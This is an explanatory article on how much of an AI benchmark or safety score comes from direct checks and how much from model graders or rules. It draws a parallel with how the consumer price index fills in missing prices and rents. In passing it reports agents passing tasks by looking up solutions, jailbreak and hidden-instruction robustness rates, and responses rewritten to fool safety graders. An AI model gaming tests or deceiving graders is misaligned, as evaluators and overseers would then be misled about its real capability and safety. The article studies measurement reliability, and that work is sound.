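# Observed and imputed components in AI safety and capability scores

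## What counts as observed and what counts as imputed

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, by giving it tasks and grading the results. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Its score is usually a single number, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers and regulators use them to judge how capable and how risky the model is.

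Part of an AI safety or capability score comes from direct checks, such as when a program runs the model's code or a person times how long a task takes. For the rest, a second language model may have decided whether an answer was right, or an expert may have guessed the length of a task that nobody timed. Statisticians call this imputation, which means filling in a value where a direct check is missing. The agencies that compile consumer price indices do it routinely, because shops close and products disappear, and they publish their rules for it. This raises the questions of how much of a reported AI score rests on imputed values, and what evaluators can learn from price statisticians about disclosing this.

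### The three terms

An observed component of a score comes from directly checking the outcome of the case being scored, for example by running a program's tests or timing a human attempt. An imputed component comes instead from a model, a rule, an expert's estimate or other cases. Either kind can be accurate or wrong.

An extrapolated estimate is an imputed value for conditions outside the range that the evaluator tested. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit METR, reports time horizons for AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures on more than a hundred tasks, so every time horizon is imputed. A horizon longer than the longest task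 in the set would also be extrapolated, and METR already warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

These labels mean little unless it is clear what the number is supposed to measure. A test run is an observation of whether code passes its tests, but at most a proxy for whether the code is good enough to use.

### One result from question to headline

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The organisations behind it have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. The testing company Artificial Analysis includes that set among the nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index, a single number for comparing language models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives enough detail to trace how a single question contributes to that number.

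The first component of a score is the test item. Subject experts wrote the questions for the original exam, and the organisers accepted a question for human review only if several leading models had failed it. The questions' difficulty was therefore observed, at least for the models of the time. It would have been imputed if it had rested on an expert's opinion that the questions were hard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that language models had written at least some of the items in 31.2% of them.

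If the model then produces an output, that output is an observation. If it does not, a rule may supply the result. In GDP.pdf, an evaluation in the same index that poses questions about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis scores errors and missing attempts as zero. Those zeros are imputed. HLE-Diamond has a subtler case, because 272 of its 1,000 questions include images. A model that cannot take images receives only the text of those questions, and Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. The results on the image questions are observed, but they measure how the model does without the images.

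A model grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, then compares the reply with the reference answer and decides whether they agree. The original exam also used a model for this, because a program that compares text character by character would reject a fraction where the reference answer is a decimal. The grader's verdict is imputed. Terminal-Bench 4.0, also in the index, has observed verdicts, because a set of tests runs on whatever the agent has built and the agent passes only if every test passes. Of the benchmarks in the literature Bean and colleagues reviewed, which ends in 2024, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, 17.1% used model graders and 13.0% used human ratings. Five of the nine evaluations in the current index use a model grader for at least part of the score. A change in grading alone can change a score. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed a slight rise in index scores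 in August to more robust grading.

Graders reach the verdict by comparing the outputs with an answer key. Contributors to the original exam had to submit a detailed solution with each answer. A reference answer is observed if someone worked it out or measured it for that specific question, and imputed if a language model generated it or an expert gave it as a best guess.

The weight is mostly a matter of choice. Artificial Analysis gives HLE-Diamond 10% of the index, for example, and that figure is neither observed nor imputed. Scales, by contrast, often come from a statistical model. The index's largest knowledge-work evaluation, AA-Briefcase, uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. Each rating is based partly on real comparisons, in which model graders judge two models' work, and partly on synthetic matches, which Artificial Analysis constructs from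 the checks each model passed. Artificial Analysis then subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 enters the index as 0.25.

One HLE-Diamond question counts for a tenth of a percentage point on that benchmark and a hundredth of a point on the index. If every result is present, averaging the results into the index adds no new imputed values. But a reader who sees only the index can't tell which parts of it came from a test run and which from a grader's opinion.

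The last step is the claim, which extends the score beyond what was tested. Phan and colleagues limited theirs, writing that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. Anyone who infers research ability from the score is extrapolating, however carefully the evaluator graded each answer.

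### Four borderline cases

Code can pass a benchmark's tests and still not be good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, and it counts an issue as solved when the model's patch (its proposed change to the code) passes a set of tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed. After an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency, roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. The pass rate is still observed, because the tests were run on those patches. It becomes an imputed value only when someone reports it as the rate of usable code.

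In the same study, METR also imputed in the other direction, counting every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, mostly without asking them. To check this rule, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and for one issue the tests had rejected valid work. The rule therefore looks reasonable for this benchmark, though 27 issues is a small sample. It would not be safe everywhere. OpenAI has pointed out that tests from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change.

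A verdict can be false even when every component behind it was observed. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked what share of the draft the second model should accept if the two are identical. The contributor worked out a key for that question and gave a figure below 1, reasoning that computer chips round numbers slightly differently. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected the key to exactly 1, since the question was about the method and not the hardware. Any program that compared a model's answer of 1 with the old key would have recorded a real mismatch and marked a correct answer wrong.

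Zhai and colleagues could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, and the accuracy of the models they tested rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average. The exam's selection process may have added to the problem by keeping questions that leading models got "wrong", since a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key has an error.

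**A paid human rater gives the verdict.** Payment does not affect whether a verdict is observed or imputed. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if peers rated their reviews highly, and did not tell them who had written each patch. Their decisions are observed because they examined the patches themselves. If they had judged the patches by title alone, their decisions would have been expert estimates, which are imputed.

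Observed judgments can still be inconsistent. When METR slipped in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. This correction is an imputed component because it assumes that the maintainers are as strict with AI patches as with human ones. It narrows the average gap between the tests and the maintainers from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2.

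Here, a maintainer's verdict on a patch counts as observed and a model grader's counts as imputed. The boundary is partly a convention, since both verdicts are judgements based on reading the patch. It is drawn here because evaluators use model graders as a cheaper substitute for trusted human judgement, and measure the graders' errors against that judgement. A model grader's verdict would therefore count as imputed even if it always matched the maintainers'.

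**A reviewer later changes a program's score.** Agents sometimes find a way to pass a task without doing it, for instance by looking up the solution. In its time-horizon work, METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs and settle the score. The program's result and the reviewers' result are both observed, but they measure somewhat different things, so a good record keeps both. Runs that nobody flagged keep the program's score under a rule that assumes, without a review, that they were legitimate. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index, instead applies an automatic penalty. An attempt scores zero if a scanner flags it for looking up the solution, so the rule supplies that score regardless of what the tests found.

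### Observed is not the same as valid

"Observed" describes where a value came from. Whether the value measures what people think it measures is a separate question, which psychologists call construct validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that people care whether a system can do mathematics, and its score on any particular mathematics benchmark is only a means of finding out. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

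According to METR's time-horizon page, agents do substantially worse when people score their work as a whole than when a program scores it. This is based on METR's *Research Update* (2025), in which an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could accept unchanged, not even the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR roughly estimates that a patch that passed still needed 26 minutes of human work on average.

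The later study with real maintainers found a smaller gap, at least partly because METR told those maintainers to overlook missing tests and the patches were far shorter. Neither study let the agent revise its work after feedback, as a human contributor would. Both also used models that are now more than a year old, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. Even with a better model, though, the tests would still check only whether the code behaves correctly on certain inputs.

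Evaluators who try to close this gap tend to impute more. FrontierCode 2.0 aims to measure whether a change is good enough for a maintainer to merge, which is much closer to what users want to know. To do so at scale, it adds a list of quality criteria to the tests, and in the Artificial Analysis version a language model judges whether the change meets those criteria. The resulting score may well be more valid than a plain pass rate, but less of it is observed.

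### Price indices and missing values

Price statisticians face a similar trade-off. A price index measures how the cost of a fixed basket of goods and services changes over time. Statisticians divide each item's new price by its old one, then average these ratios, weighted by how much households spend on each item. Suppose a basket holds only bread, with a weight of 20%, and rent, with 80%. Bread goes from $2.00 to $2.10, a ratio of 1.05, and rent from $1,000 to $1,020, a ratio of 1.02. The index is 0.2 × 1.05 + 0.8 × 1.02 = 1.026, so prices have risen 2.6%. If nobody could collect the new price of bread, it would have to be imputed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Imputation*, names two ways to do this in the US index: home-cell imputation, which uses prices collected for the same item in the same area, and carry-forward imputation, which uses last month's price. If other bread in the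 area rose 4%, the home-cell method gives an overall rise of 2.4%, while carrying the old price forward gives 1.6%. An AI index has much the same structure, with tasks as the basket and results in place of price ratios.

Whether a filled-in value can be trusted depends largely on why the real one is missing. Data are missing at random when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, given everything on record. A run lost because a server failed for unrelated reasons meets this condition, and similar runs are a fair guide to how it would have ended. The human task times in METR's time-horizon work probably do not meet it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. Someone who would have needed twenty hours is more likely to give up than someone who needs five, so the longest times are the most likely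 to be missing, and the average of the rest is too short. METR thinks its times are probably too long overall, however, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional who does such work every day.

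## How the consumer price index fills in missing prices

Each month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects roughly 100,000 prices of goods and services and 8,000 rents for the consumer price index (CPI), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). Some are always missing, for instance because a product has sold out or nobody answers the door at a rented house. The BLS fills these gaps by trying three methods in a fixed order.

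### The three methods in order

The BLS starts with home-cell imputation, which uses other prices from the same cell. A cell is one category of item in one area, such as bread in Philadelphia. If the cell has too few collected prices, the BLS uses different-cell imputation and borrows the price change from another area or a related category. As a last resort, it uses carry-forward imputation and treats the price as unchanged.

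The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains this order. The CPI is supposed to measure what people paid in the current month, so this month's price change for a similar item is better evidence than an old price or a forecast.

Suppose the BLS wants ten bread prices in one city, all with equal weight. It collects eight, which have risen by 1% on average. Home-cell imputation assigns the missing two the same 1% rise, so the result is (8 × 1% + 2 × 1%) / 10 = 1%. If the BLS instead used a 3% rise from another area for those two, the result would be (8 × 1% + 2 × 3%) / 10 = 1.4%. Carrying the old prices forward would give 0.8%. The result therefore ranges from 0.8% to 1.4% depending on the method, although with eight prices collected the BLS would normally use the home cell.

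Home-cell imputation leaves the average at 1% because it only adds values equal to that average. Dropping the two missing loaves would have the same effect. The result is right only if the prices of those two loaves rose by the same average as the other eight. If they rose by 3%, the true figure is 1.4% and the home-cell result is too low.

The method can also make an average look more precise than it is. Statisticians usually express the uncertainty of an average as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of their number. If the eight collected price changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the standard error is 2/√8, or 0.71 points. Someone who treats all ten values as collected will get a smaller standard deviation, because the two added values equal the average, and will then divide it by √10 instead of √8. This gives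 a standard error of 0.56 points, which is 21% lower, although the added values contain no new information about the price of bread.

*Addressing missing consumer expenditure data due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations* (Stockburger and Perrins, 2026) describes a BLS test of how missing months affect estimates of household spending. The agency took complete data for 2024, removed October and November, and doubled the weight of the September and December spending diaries to compensate, which is much like filling the gap with an average. Across 546 spending categories, the median change in average spending was −0.18%, but the median standard error rose by about 9%. Average spending fell by more than 3.4% in a quarter of the categories and rose by more than 2.7% in another quarter.

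### A percentage of imputed prices, not of all prices

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly table, *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent*, showing how often it used each method for goods and services. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reported that the different-cell share was 9% in February 2025 and had reached 36% by August. The share has stayed high since. The table lists 62% home-cell, 38% different-cell and 0% carry-forward for October 2026.

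The rise followed cuts in price collection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) stopped collecting prices in Lincoln and Provo in April 2025 and in Buffalo in June, and suspended about 15% of the sample, on average, in the other 72 areas, according to its *More information on CPI collection reductions*. In an email to economists, reported in NewsNation's *Inflation data threatened by government hiring freeze as tariffs loom*, the BLS attributed the cuts to a staffing shortage. With fewer prices in each cell, the BLS more often has to fill in missing prices using data from outside the cell.

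The effect on the national index may be small. According to the Congressional Research Service, when the BLS recalculated past inflation without the three cities, the 12-month rate changed by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. But that simulation left out the larger cut of 15% in the other areas, and the BLS had not measured the effect on local indexes or individual items.

The three percentages in the table add up to 100, so they are shares of the imputed prices. The table excludes collected prices and rents. Bloomberg Law correctly described the 36% as a share of imputed prices, but others did not. Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025) labeled the same series as the share of different-cell imputation "in CPI". Deep News' *Growing Concerns as U.S. CPI "Estimation Ratio" Surges to 36%* (2025) went further and described it as the proportion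 of prices in the August report that came from this method. A reader of either could easily conclude that the BLS had used different-cell imputation for more than a third of the index.

The different-cell share can rise while the data improve. If the BLS fills ten gaps from the home cell and five from other cells, the share is 33%. If it then collects five of the prices it had been filling from the home cell, the share rises to 50%, although there are five fewer gaps.

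Boyle (2025) points out in *The Case Of The Missing Prices* that the BLS does not disclose what share of all prices it imputes. He assumes the share is more than 15%, but he bases this on the part of the sample that the BLS had stopped collecting, which is not a count of imputed prices.

The response rate for the consumer price index does not show what share of prices was imputed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Response Rates for the Consumer Price Indexes* explains that an imputed price counts as "used" if it goes into the calculation. Bloomberg News' *US CPI Response Rate Stays Weak, Questioning Accuracy of Data* (2024) reported that the BLS had used 71% of its surveys in the 2023 calculation, down from nearly 80% before the pandemic. That 71% already includes imputed prices, so the other 29% cannot be read as the share imputed.

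According to a research measure that the BLS calculated for 2019 to 2023, the agency collected about 64% of the prices in its sample, by weight, in July 2023, down from 70% in January 2020. Imputation could therefore have supplied at most about 36% in July 2023. The real share was probably lower, because the BLS leaves some uncollected prices out altogether, such as those of out-of-season clothes.

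If the BLS imputed between 15% and 36% of all prices in August 2025, different-cell imputation supplied between 5% and 13% of all prices, well below the 36% in the headline. Both ends of that range are uncertain, and the upper end is based on data from before the 2025 cuts.

Even an exact count of imputed prices would depend partly on how the agency treats missing ones. In the bread example, the average is 1% whether the BLS fills in the two missing prices from the home cell or drops them. An agency could therefore report a lower imputed share by dropping missing prices, without making the index more accurate.

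### Owners' equivalent rent

The CPI uses a separate survey for housing. Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026), in *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter*, report that shelter makes up more than 30% of the CPI and that two components account for over 90% of shelter. These are the rent that tenants pay and owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent the homes they live in.

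The index includes owners' equivalent rent, which nobody actually pays, because owners use housing every month just as tenants do, even if they have no mortgage. House prices would be a poor substitute because a house is also an investment. The BLS calculates owners' equivalent rent from what tenants pay for the rented homes in its sample. It subtracts the cost of any utilities included in each rent, then weights the homes to represent owners instead of renters.

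Owners' equivalent rent is therefore imputed even in a month when every tenant responds. A BLS employee could have gone to the shop and written down a missing bread price, but homeowners pay no rent on their own homes, so nobody can check the estimate against an actual rent. No single run of an AI agent could confirm its time horizon either, because the time horizon is a point on a fitted curve.

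### The missing rents of October 2025

A government shutdown stopped nearly all CPI collection from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The BLS did not collect October's prices afterwards. It considered doing so costly and possibly inaccurate, because its surveys do not rely on people's memories. It also did not have the staff to collect two months of data in two weeks.

Home-cell and different-cell imputation both need some prices from the current month, and the surveys had produced none for October. The BLS therefore carried every survey price forward, which for goods and services generally meant repeating September's prices. Most of the error was gone a month later, when the BLS compared November's prices with the repeated ones and so picked up two months of change at once. The agency issued no October CPI release, and its table of imputation sources shows only dashes for October, the one month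 in which it carried every survey price forward.

Rents took longer to correct. The BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year, so its latest rents for the October panel were from April. Normally it divides a panel's current rents by those from six months earlier and takes the sixth root to get the average monthly change. Because the BLS copied April's rents into October, the ratio and its sixth root were both 1, and the indexes for rent and owners' equivalent rent stayed at their September levels.

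The error carried over into the following months because the BLS calculates each month's index from the previous one. It disappeared in April 2026, when the agency returned to the same panel. Suppose rents rise by 0.3% every month. In April 2026 the BLS compares the new rents with the copied ones, which are really a year old, and finds a ratio of 1.003¹², or about 1.037. The sixth root of that is about 1.006, so the index rises by 0.6% in one month and makes up for the month it missed. The real index followed a similar pattern, with owners' equivalent rent rising by 0.24% in March 2026 and by 0.47% in April.

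In May 2026 the BLS published a comparison of four other ways it could have filled the gap, one of them in two versions. The table gives the resulting 12-month increases in owners' equivalent rent.

| How October is filled in | 12 months to October 2025 | 12 months to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward, as published | 3.29% | 3.29% |
| Interpolation: average of the September and November changes | 3.57% | 3.29% |
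| Backcast: the November change, used again for October | 3.65% | 3.29% |
| Forecast: average change for the same panel since April 2021 | 3.73% | 3.29% |
| Categorical average, without an adjustment for ageing homes | 3.78% | 3.29% |
| Categorical average, with that adjustment | 3.90% | 3.28% |

The categorical average randomly assigns each home a rent rise, a fall or no change, based on how rents in the panel have changed since 2021, and then applies the average size of such a change. The adjustment for ageing is a form of quality adjustment. If a home has worn down while its rent stayed the same, the adjustment treats it as slightly more expensive.

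Every alternative gave a higher figure than the published one, by 0.28 to 0.61 percentage points. The forecast and the categorical averages were highest because they draw on years when rents were rising faster, while interpolation and backcasting use the neighbouring months, when rents were rising slowly. Tenants' rents followed the same pattern, with a published increase of 3.02% and alternatives from 3.27% to 3.56%.

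By April 2026 the methods agreed almost exactly, because the same newly collected rents had replaced all the guesses. This confirms that the error was temporary, as the BLS had said it would be. It doesn't show which method was closest in October, because nobody collected October's rents. But for six months the difference was large enough to matter to anyone following inflation. In March 2026 the published 12-month increase in owners' equivalent rent was still 3.09%, while the alternative methods gave between 3.37% and 3.69%.

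The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) knew that rents had probably changed, and its guidance warns that carry-forward imputation can understate inflation when prices are rising. It kept to the rule for three reasons. The BLS explains that switching to an untested method at the last minute could have looked like manipulating the figures. Its computer systems were also built around the existing order of methods, and changing and retesting them would have delayed the November index considerably. Finally, a change of this size would have required a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and a public comment period.

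These are good reasons for not improvising, but they do not justify having such a crude last resort in the first place. The BLS now says it may consider a better method for large interruptions. It already interpolated where the published index did not depend on the result. To calculate seasonal adjustments, it approximated most of the missing October values by averaging September and November. It had more time to deal with the spending data lost in the same shutdown, so it compared three approaches and consulted two panels of outside experts. Both panels told it to put publishing on time first, and it chose the approach that required the fewest changes to its systems.

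An AI evaluator faces the same choice when test runs fail shortly before a model's release. A rule fixed in advance may be crude, but nobody can accuse the evaluator of picking it to suit the result.

### Tenants who do not respond

Unlike the shutdown, which affected one month, nonresponse affects the housing survey all the time. Loewenstein and colleagues report that nearly 40% of the homes in the survey now have imputed rents. Some of these homes are vacant, but in most cases the BLS could not reach anyone or the person it reached refused to take part. The agency still includes every eligible home in its calculation.

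The BLS usually fills in missing rents with a method that resembles home-cell imputation. It sorts the homes in each city into three equal groups by their rent six months earlier, then gives each home that did not respond the average rent change of its group. Before this step, it fills in the rents of vacant homes, assuming that a newly vacant home will go to a new tenant at a new rent, and it treats those values as data from then on. The rent from six months earlier may itself be imputed, since 40% of nonresponse imputations are part of a gap that lasts more than one survey round.

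The method gives the right average if, within a city and rent group, homes without responses have the same rent changes as homes with them. This missing-at-random condition does not seem to hold. Recently, responses have been missing for about half of single-family homes, roughly double the rate for apartments, and apartment rents have risen faster than those of detached houses. Long-term tenants also appear less likely to respond than new tenants, who tend to get the largest increases. The evidence on tenancy is weaker because the BLS often cannot tell whether a home without a response has a new tenant. Rent level, which the BLS does take into account, has little to do with who responds.

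A characteristic can bias the index only if it is related both to who responds and to how fast rents rise. Length of tenancy seems to meet both conditions. New tenants are overrepresented among the homes that respond, so the current method probably assigns rent increases that are too large to the homes that don't respond.

Loewenstein and colleagues recalculated the rent index with several other methods to see how much this matters:

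- Grouping homes by type of building, or by nothing except city and month, gave almost the same inflation rate as the current method.
- Grouping them by recorded length of tenancy lowered annual rent inflation by about 0.05 percentage points in most periods and by 0.2 points in 2020 and 2021. An index that started in January 2000 would have grown by 1.5 points less in total.
- Using data from another national survey to estimate how many non-responding homes have new tenants lowered annual inflation by up to 0.25 points. The three economists prefer this method.

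In their simplified model of the survey, the choice of method could bias the index by as much as 0.8 points. The differences they found in the real data are much smaller.

An error in an imputed rent cancels out once the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects an actual rent for the home again. Suppose a home rents for $1,000. At the next survey, the BLS imputes $1,050 when the true rent is $1,030, and six months later it collects a rent of $1,060. The first measured increase is too large, at 5%, and the second is too small, at just under 1%. Multiplied together, they give 1.05 × (1,060 / 1,050) = 1.06, which is the correct total increase of 6%.

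Errors in imputed rents cancel out only for homes that respond again before they leave the survey. Since 2012 the BLS has replaced about a sixth of its sample every year to keep it representative of the homes people rent. Over that time, the share of departing homes that did not respond to their final survey has risen from 15% to 40%.

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that the current method causes little bias, because the different methods produced similar indexes. This is reasonable evidence, but all of the methods fill gaps using homes that did respond. If the homes that did not respond differ in some way that the survey does not record, every method could be wrong in the same direction.

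To check individual imputations, the three economists hid collected rents one at a time and imputed them with the current method, which overstated rent changes by 0.20% on average. For homes that had started responding again after a gap, the average error was 1.17% and the median 1.83%. These homes are probably more like the ones that never respond, but their errors had longer to build up, and some may have had new tenants whom the BLS did not know about. No one can check the imputed rents of homes that left the survey without responding, because the BLS never collected a later rent to compare them with.

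## Verdicts and answer keys supplied by models

Unlike an imputed rent for a home that has left the survey, a model grader's verdict is easy to check later, because the answer is still on file and a person can judge it again. But this takes time, so evaluators usually check only a sample, and most verdicts enter the score unchecked.

### How a model grader works

Phan and colleagues graded Humanity's Last Exam with o3-mini, an OpenAI model, and published the instructions they gave it. For each question, a script puts the question, the tested model's full response and the reference answer into one prompt. The grader must extract the final answer from the response, explain any meaningful difference from the reference answer, and finish with a yes or a no. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem itself or argue for another answer, but allow a small margin of error on numbers. The script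 then calculates the percentage of questions marked yes, so 1,000 yeses on 2,500 questions give 40%.

A grader distorts average scores even if its error rates are the same for every model. If it wrongly fails 5% of correct answers and wrongly passes 5% of incorrect ones, a model that is right on 30% of the questions scores 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32%, and a model that is right on 90% scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%. This narrows the gap between the two models from 60 points to 54. Evaluators who have measured both error rates can correct for this statistically.

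### From answer matching to open-ended audits

Scoring an answer with a rubric requires more judgment from the grader than matching it against a key. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI collected 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write criteria for a good reply to each one. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1, the grader, decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

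Suppose a reply can earn 7 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 5 for giving a wrong dose. If it advises emergency care but doesn't ask about other symptoms and gives a wrong dose, it scores (7 − 5) / 10 = 20%. If the grader overlooks the wrong dose, the same reply scores 70%.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applies rubrics to much larger pieces of work. An AI agent tries to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch, and a grader reads its code and output. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements, which the benchmark's developers wrote with the papers' authors.

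Pairwise comparison uses no fixed list. The grader sees two pieces of work and picks the better one, so it also decides what "better" means. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. AA-Briefcase, from the Artificial Analysis index, uses models as graders instead.

Rubric scores and Elo ratings can rank the same models differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports both for five models on AA-Briefcase. The model with the highest Elo rating, 1800, ranks fourth on the rubric with 61.2%. Another model scores slightly higher on the rubric, 61.8%, but has an Elo rating of 1611. Under the Elo formula, a 189-point gap means the higher-rated model should win about 75% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis builds part of the Elo rating from rubric checks, so the disagreement probably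 comes from the direct comparisons, where a grader can also reward presentation.

In an open-ended behavioural audit, one model typically invents a situation and plays the user, and a second model reads the transcript and rates it for general faults such as deception. Nobody has written an answer key or a list of criteria for the particular conversation. Anthropic uses an "automated alignment assessment" to compare its models, and reported that Claude Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Models can supply both the test items and the verdicts in these audits, so the tested model's behaviour is almost the only observed component.

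The table sorts some well-known evaluations by who or what issues the verdict.

| Evaluation | Who or what issues the verdict | What the verdict relies on |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Program | The software project's tests |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Program | Tests of what the agent built |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Model grader | Reference answers from human experts |
| HealthBench | Model grader | Criteria from physicians |
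| PaperBench | Model grader | Rubrics written with the papers' authors |
| AA-Briefcase | Model graders | A rubric and direct comparisons |
| GDPval | Human professionals | Direct comparison with an expert's work |

GDPval also has an experimental model grader, because grading by professionals is slow and expensive. Anyone quoting a GDPval result therefore needs to say whether professionals or the model graded the work.

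### Ten evaluations from one system card

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows how much a reader can learn about verdicts from one. The count below covers its model safety chapter and OpenAI's own tests in its robustness chapter. It excludes tests that OpenAI ran with outside organisations. Each set of test cases with its own reported result counts once, however many categories it has.

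| What the verdict decides | Evaluations | Number | Grader identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a response or action is safe | Challenging prompts; self-harm and violence; users under 18; agent tasks; images | 5 | 0 |
| Whether the model helps with legitimate requests | Over-refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Whether a jailbreak drew out harmful help | Fixed prompts; conversations of several turns | 2 | 0 |
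| Whether the model obeyed an instruction it should have ignored | Instructions hidden in outside content; users overriding the developer | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI does not state whether a program, a person or a model issued the verdicts in any of the ten evaluations, or how often the verdicts were wrong. It mentions graders only to warn that they change over time, which is one reason not to compare the scores with those in earlier cards. The safety, helpfulness and jailbreak evaluations all require a person or model to read and understand the response. People are unlikely to have read every response, so models probably issued most of these verdicts. In the other two evaluations, a program could decide some cases, for instance by checking whether an agent sent a file to an attacker.

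The missing information matters most when scores are close to 100%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks through instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If the grader wrongly marked one safe response in a thousand as a failure, about half of the 0.21% would be false alarms. If it missed some successful attacks, the true failure rate would be higher than 0.21%. Such small errors can't explain the improvement, but they greatly affect the exact failure rate.

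The card also gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed jailbreak prompts. Such intervals normally account for the limited number of prompts but not for possible errors in the verdicts.

OpenAI's capability results rely more on programs. *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that announced the model, features four benchmarks that a program can score. It can run tests for Terminal-Bench 4.0, compare final answers for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, record whether a level is complete in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and check whether the model clicked the right place on a screen for ScreenSpot-Pro. There is no such test for whether a reply to a suicidal user is safe. For OpenAI at least, safety scores seem to contain a larger imputed component than the best-known capability scores.

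HealthBench is an exception among the card's health and safety tests because its developers published both the grading method and a comparison with physicians.

### How often graders agree with people

To measure a grader's errors, evaluators have people judge some of the same answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did this for pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers to 80 questions. Patwardhan and colleagues tested their experimental grader this way on professional work. For safety, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared several graders' verdicts with the majority view of three experts on whether a response gave harmful help.

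| Study | Sample | Agreement of grader with humans | Agreement among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 80 questions, about 3,000 human votes | 85% | 81% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Public set of 220 tasks | 66% | 71% |
| Chao and colleagues | 300 responses | 91% | About 95% |

The 85% figure excludes ties, so guessing would reach 50%. The 91% is for the best grader that Chao and colleagues compared, the open model Llama 3 70B with a suitable prompt. Llama Guard, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content, agreed with the experts on only 72% of the same responses. The choice of grader can therefore change a safety score a great deal, even if the tested model's responses stay the same.

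Simple agreement can also overstate a grader's accuracy. If 95% of responses are safe, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time but finds no unsafe responses. HealthBench and PaperBench therefore report F1 scores, which combine the share of a grader's flags that are correct with the share of cases it should flag that it does flag. A perfect grader has an F1 score of 1. In HealthBench's test of about 60,000 judgements, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, averaged over "met" and "not met" verdicts, and it beat the average physician's score in five of seven subject areas. The best PaperBench grader scored 0.83, but PaperBench tested it on only five partial replications with human grades.

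These graders all date from 2023 to 2025. Newer ones are probably better at the same tasks, but the answers they grade have also become longer and more difficult. Agreement rates from the older studies are therefore weak evidence of how well a current grader performs on current material.

Agreement can also fall sharply when the style of the answers changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful responses in other styles, and the share that safety graders missed rose by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. When they altered responses to deceive the graders, some graders classified every harmful response as safe. A grader checked on one model's responses may therefore fail on those of a model that writes differently.

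### Errors that do not average out

More test questions reduce random error but not grader bias. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error of the score is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.5 with 10,000. If the grader inflates the scores of its own developer's models by 3 points, it does so on both tests, and the larger test makes the inflated score look more certain.

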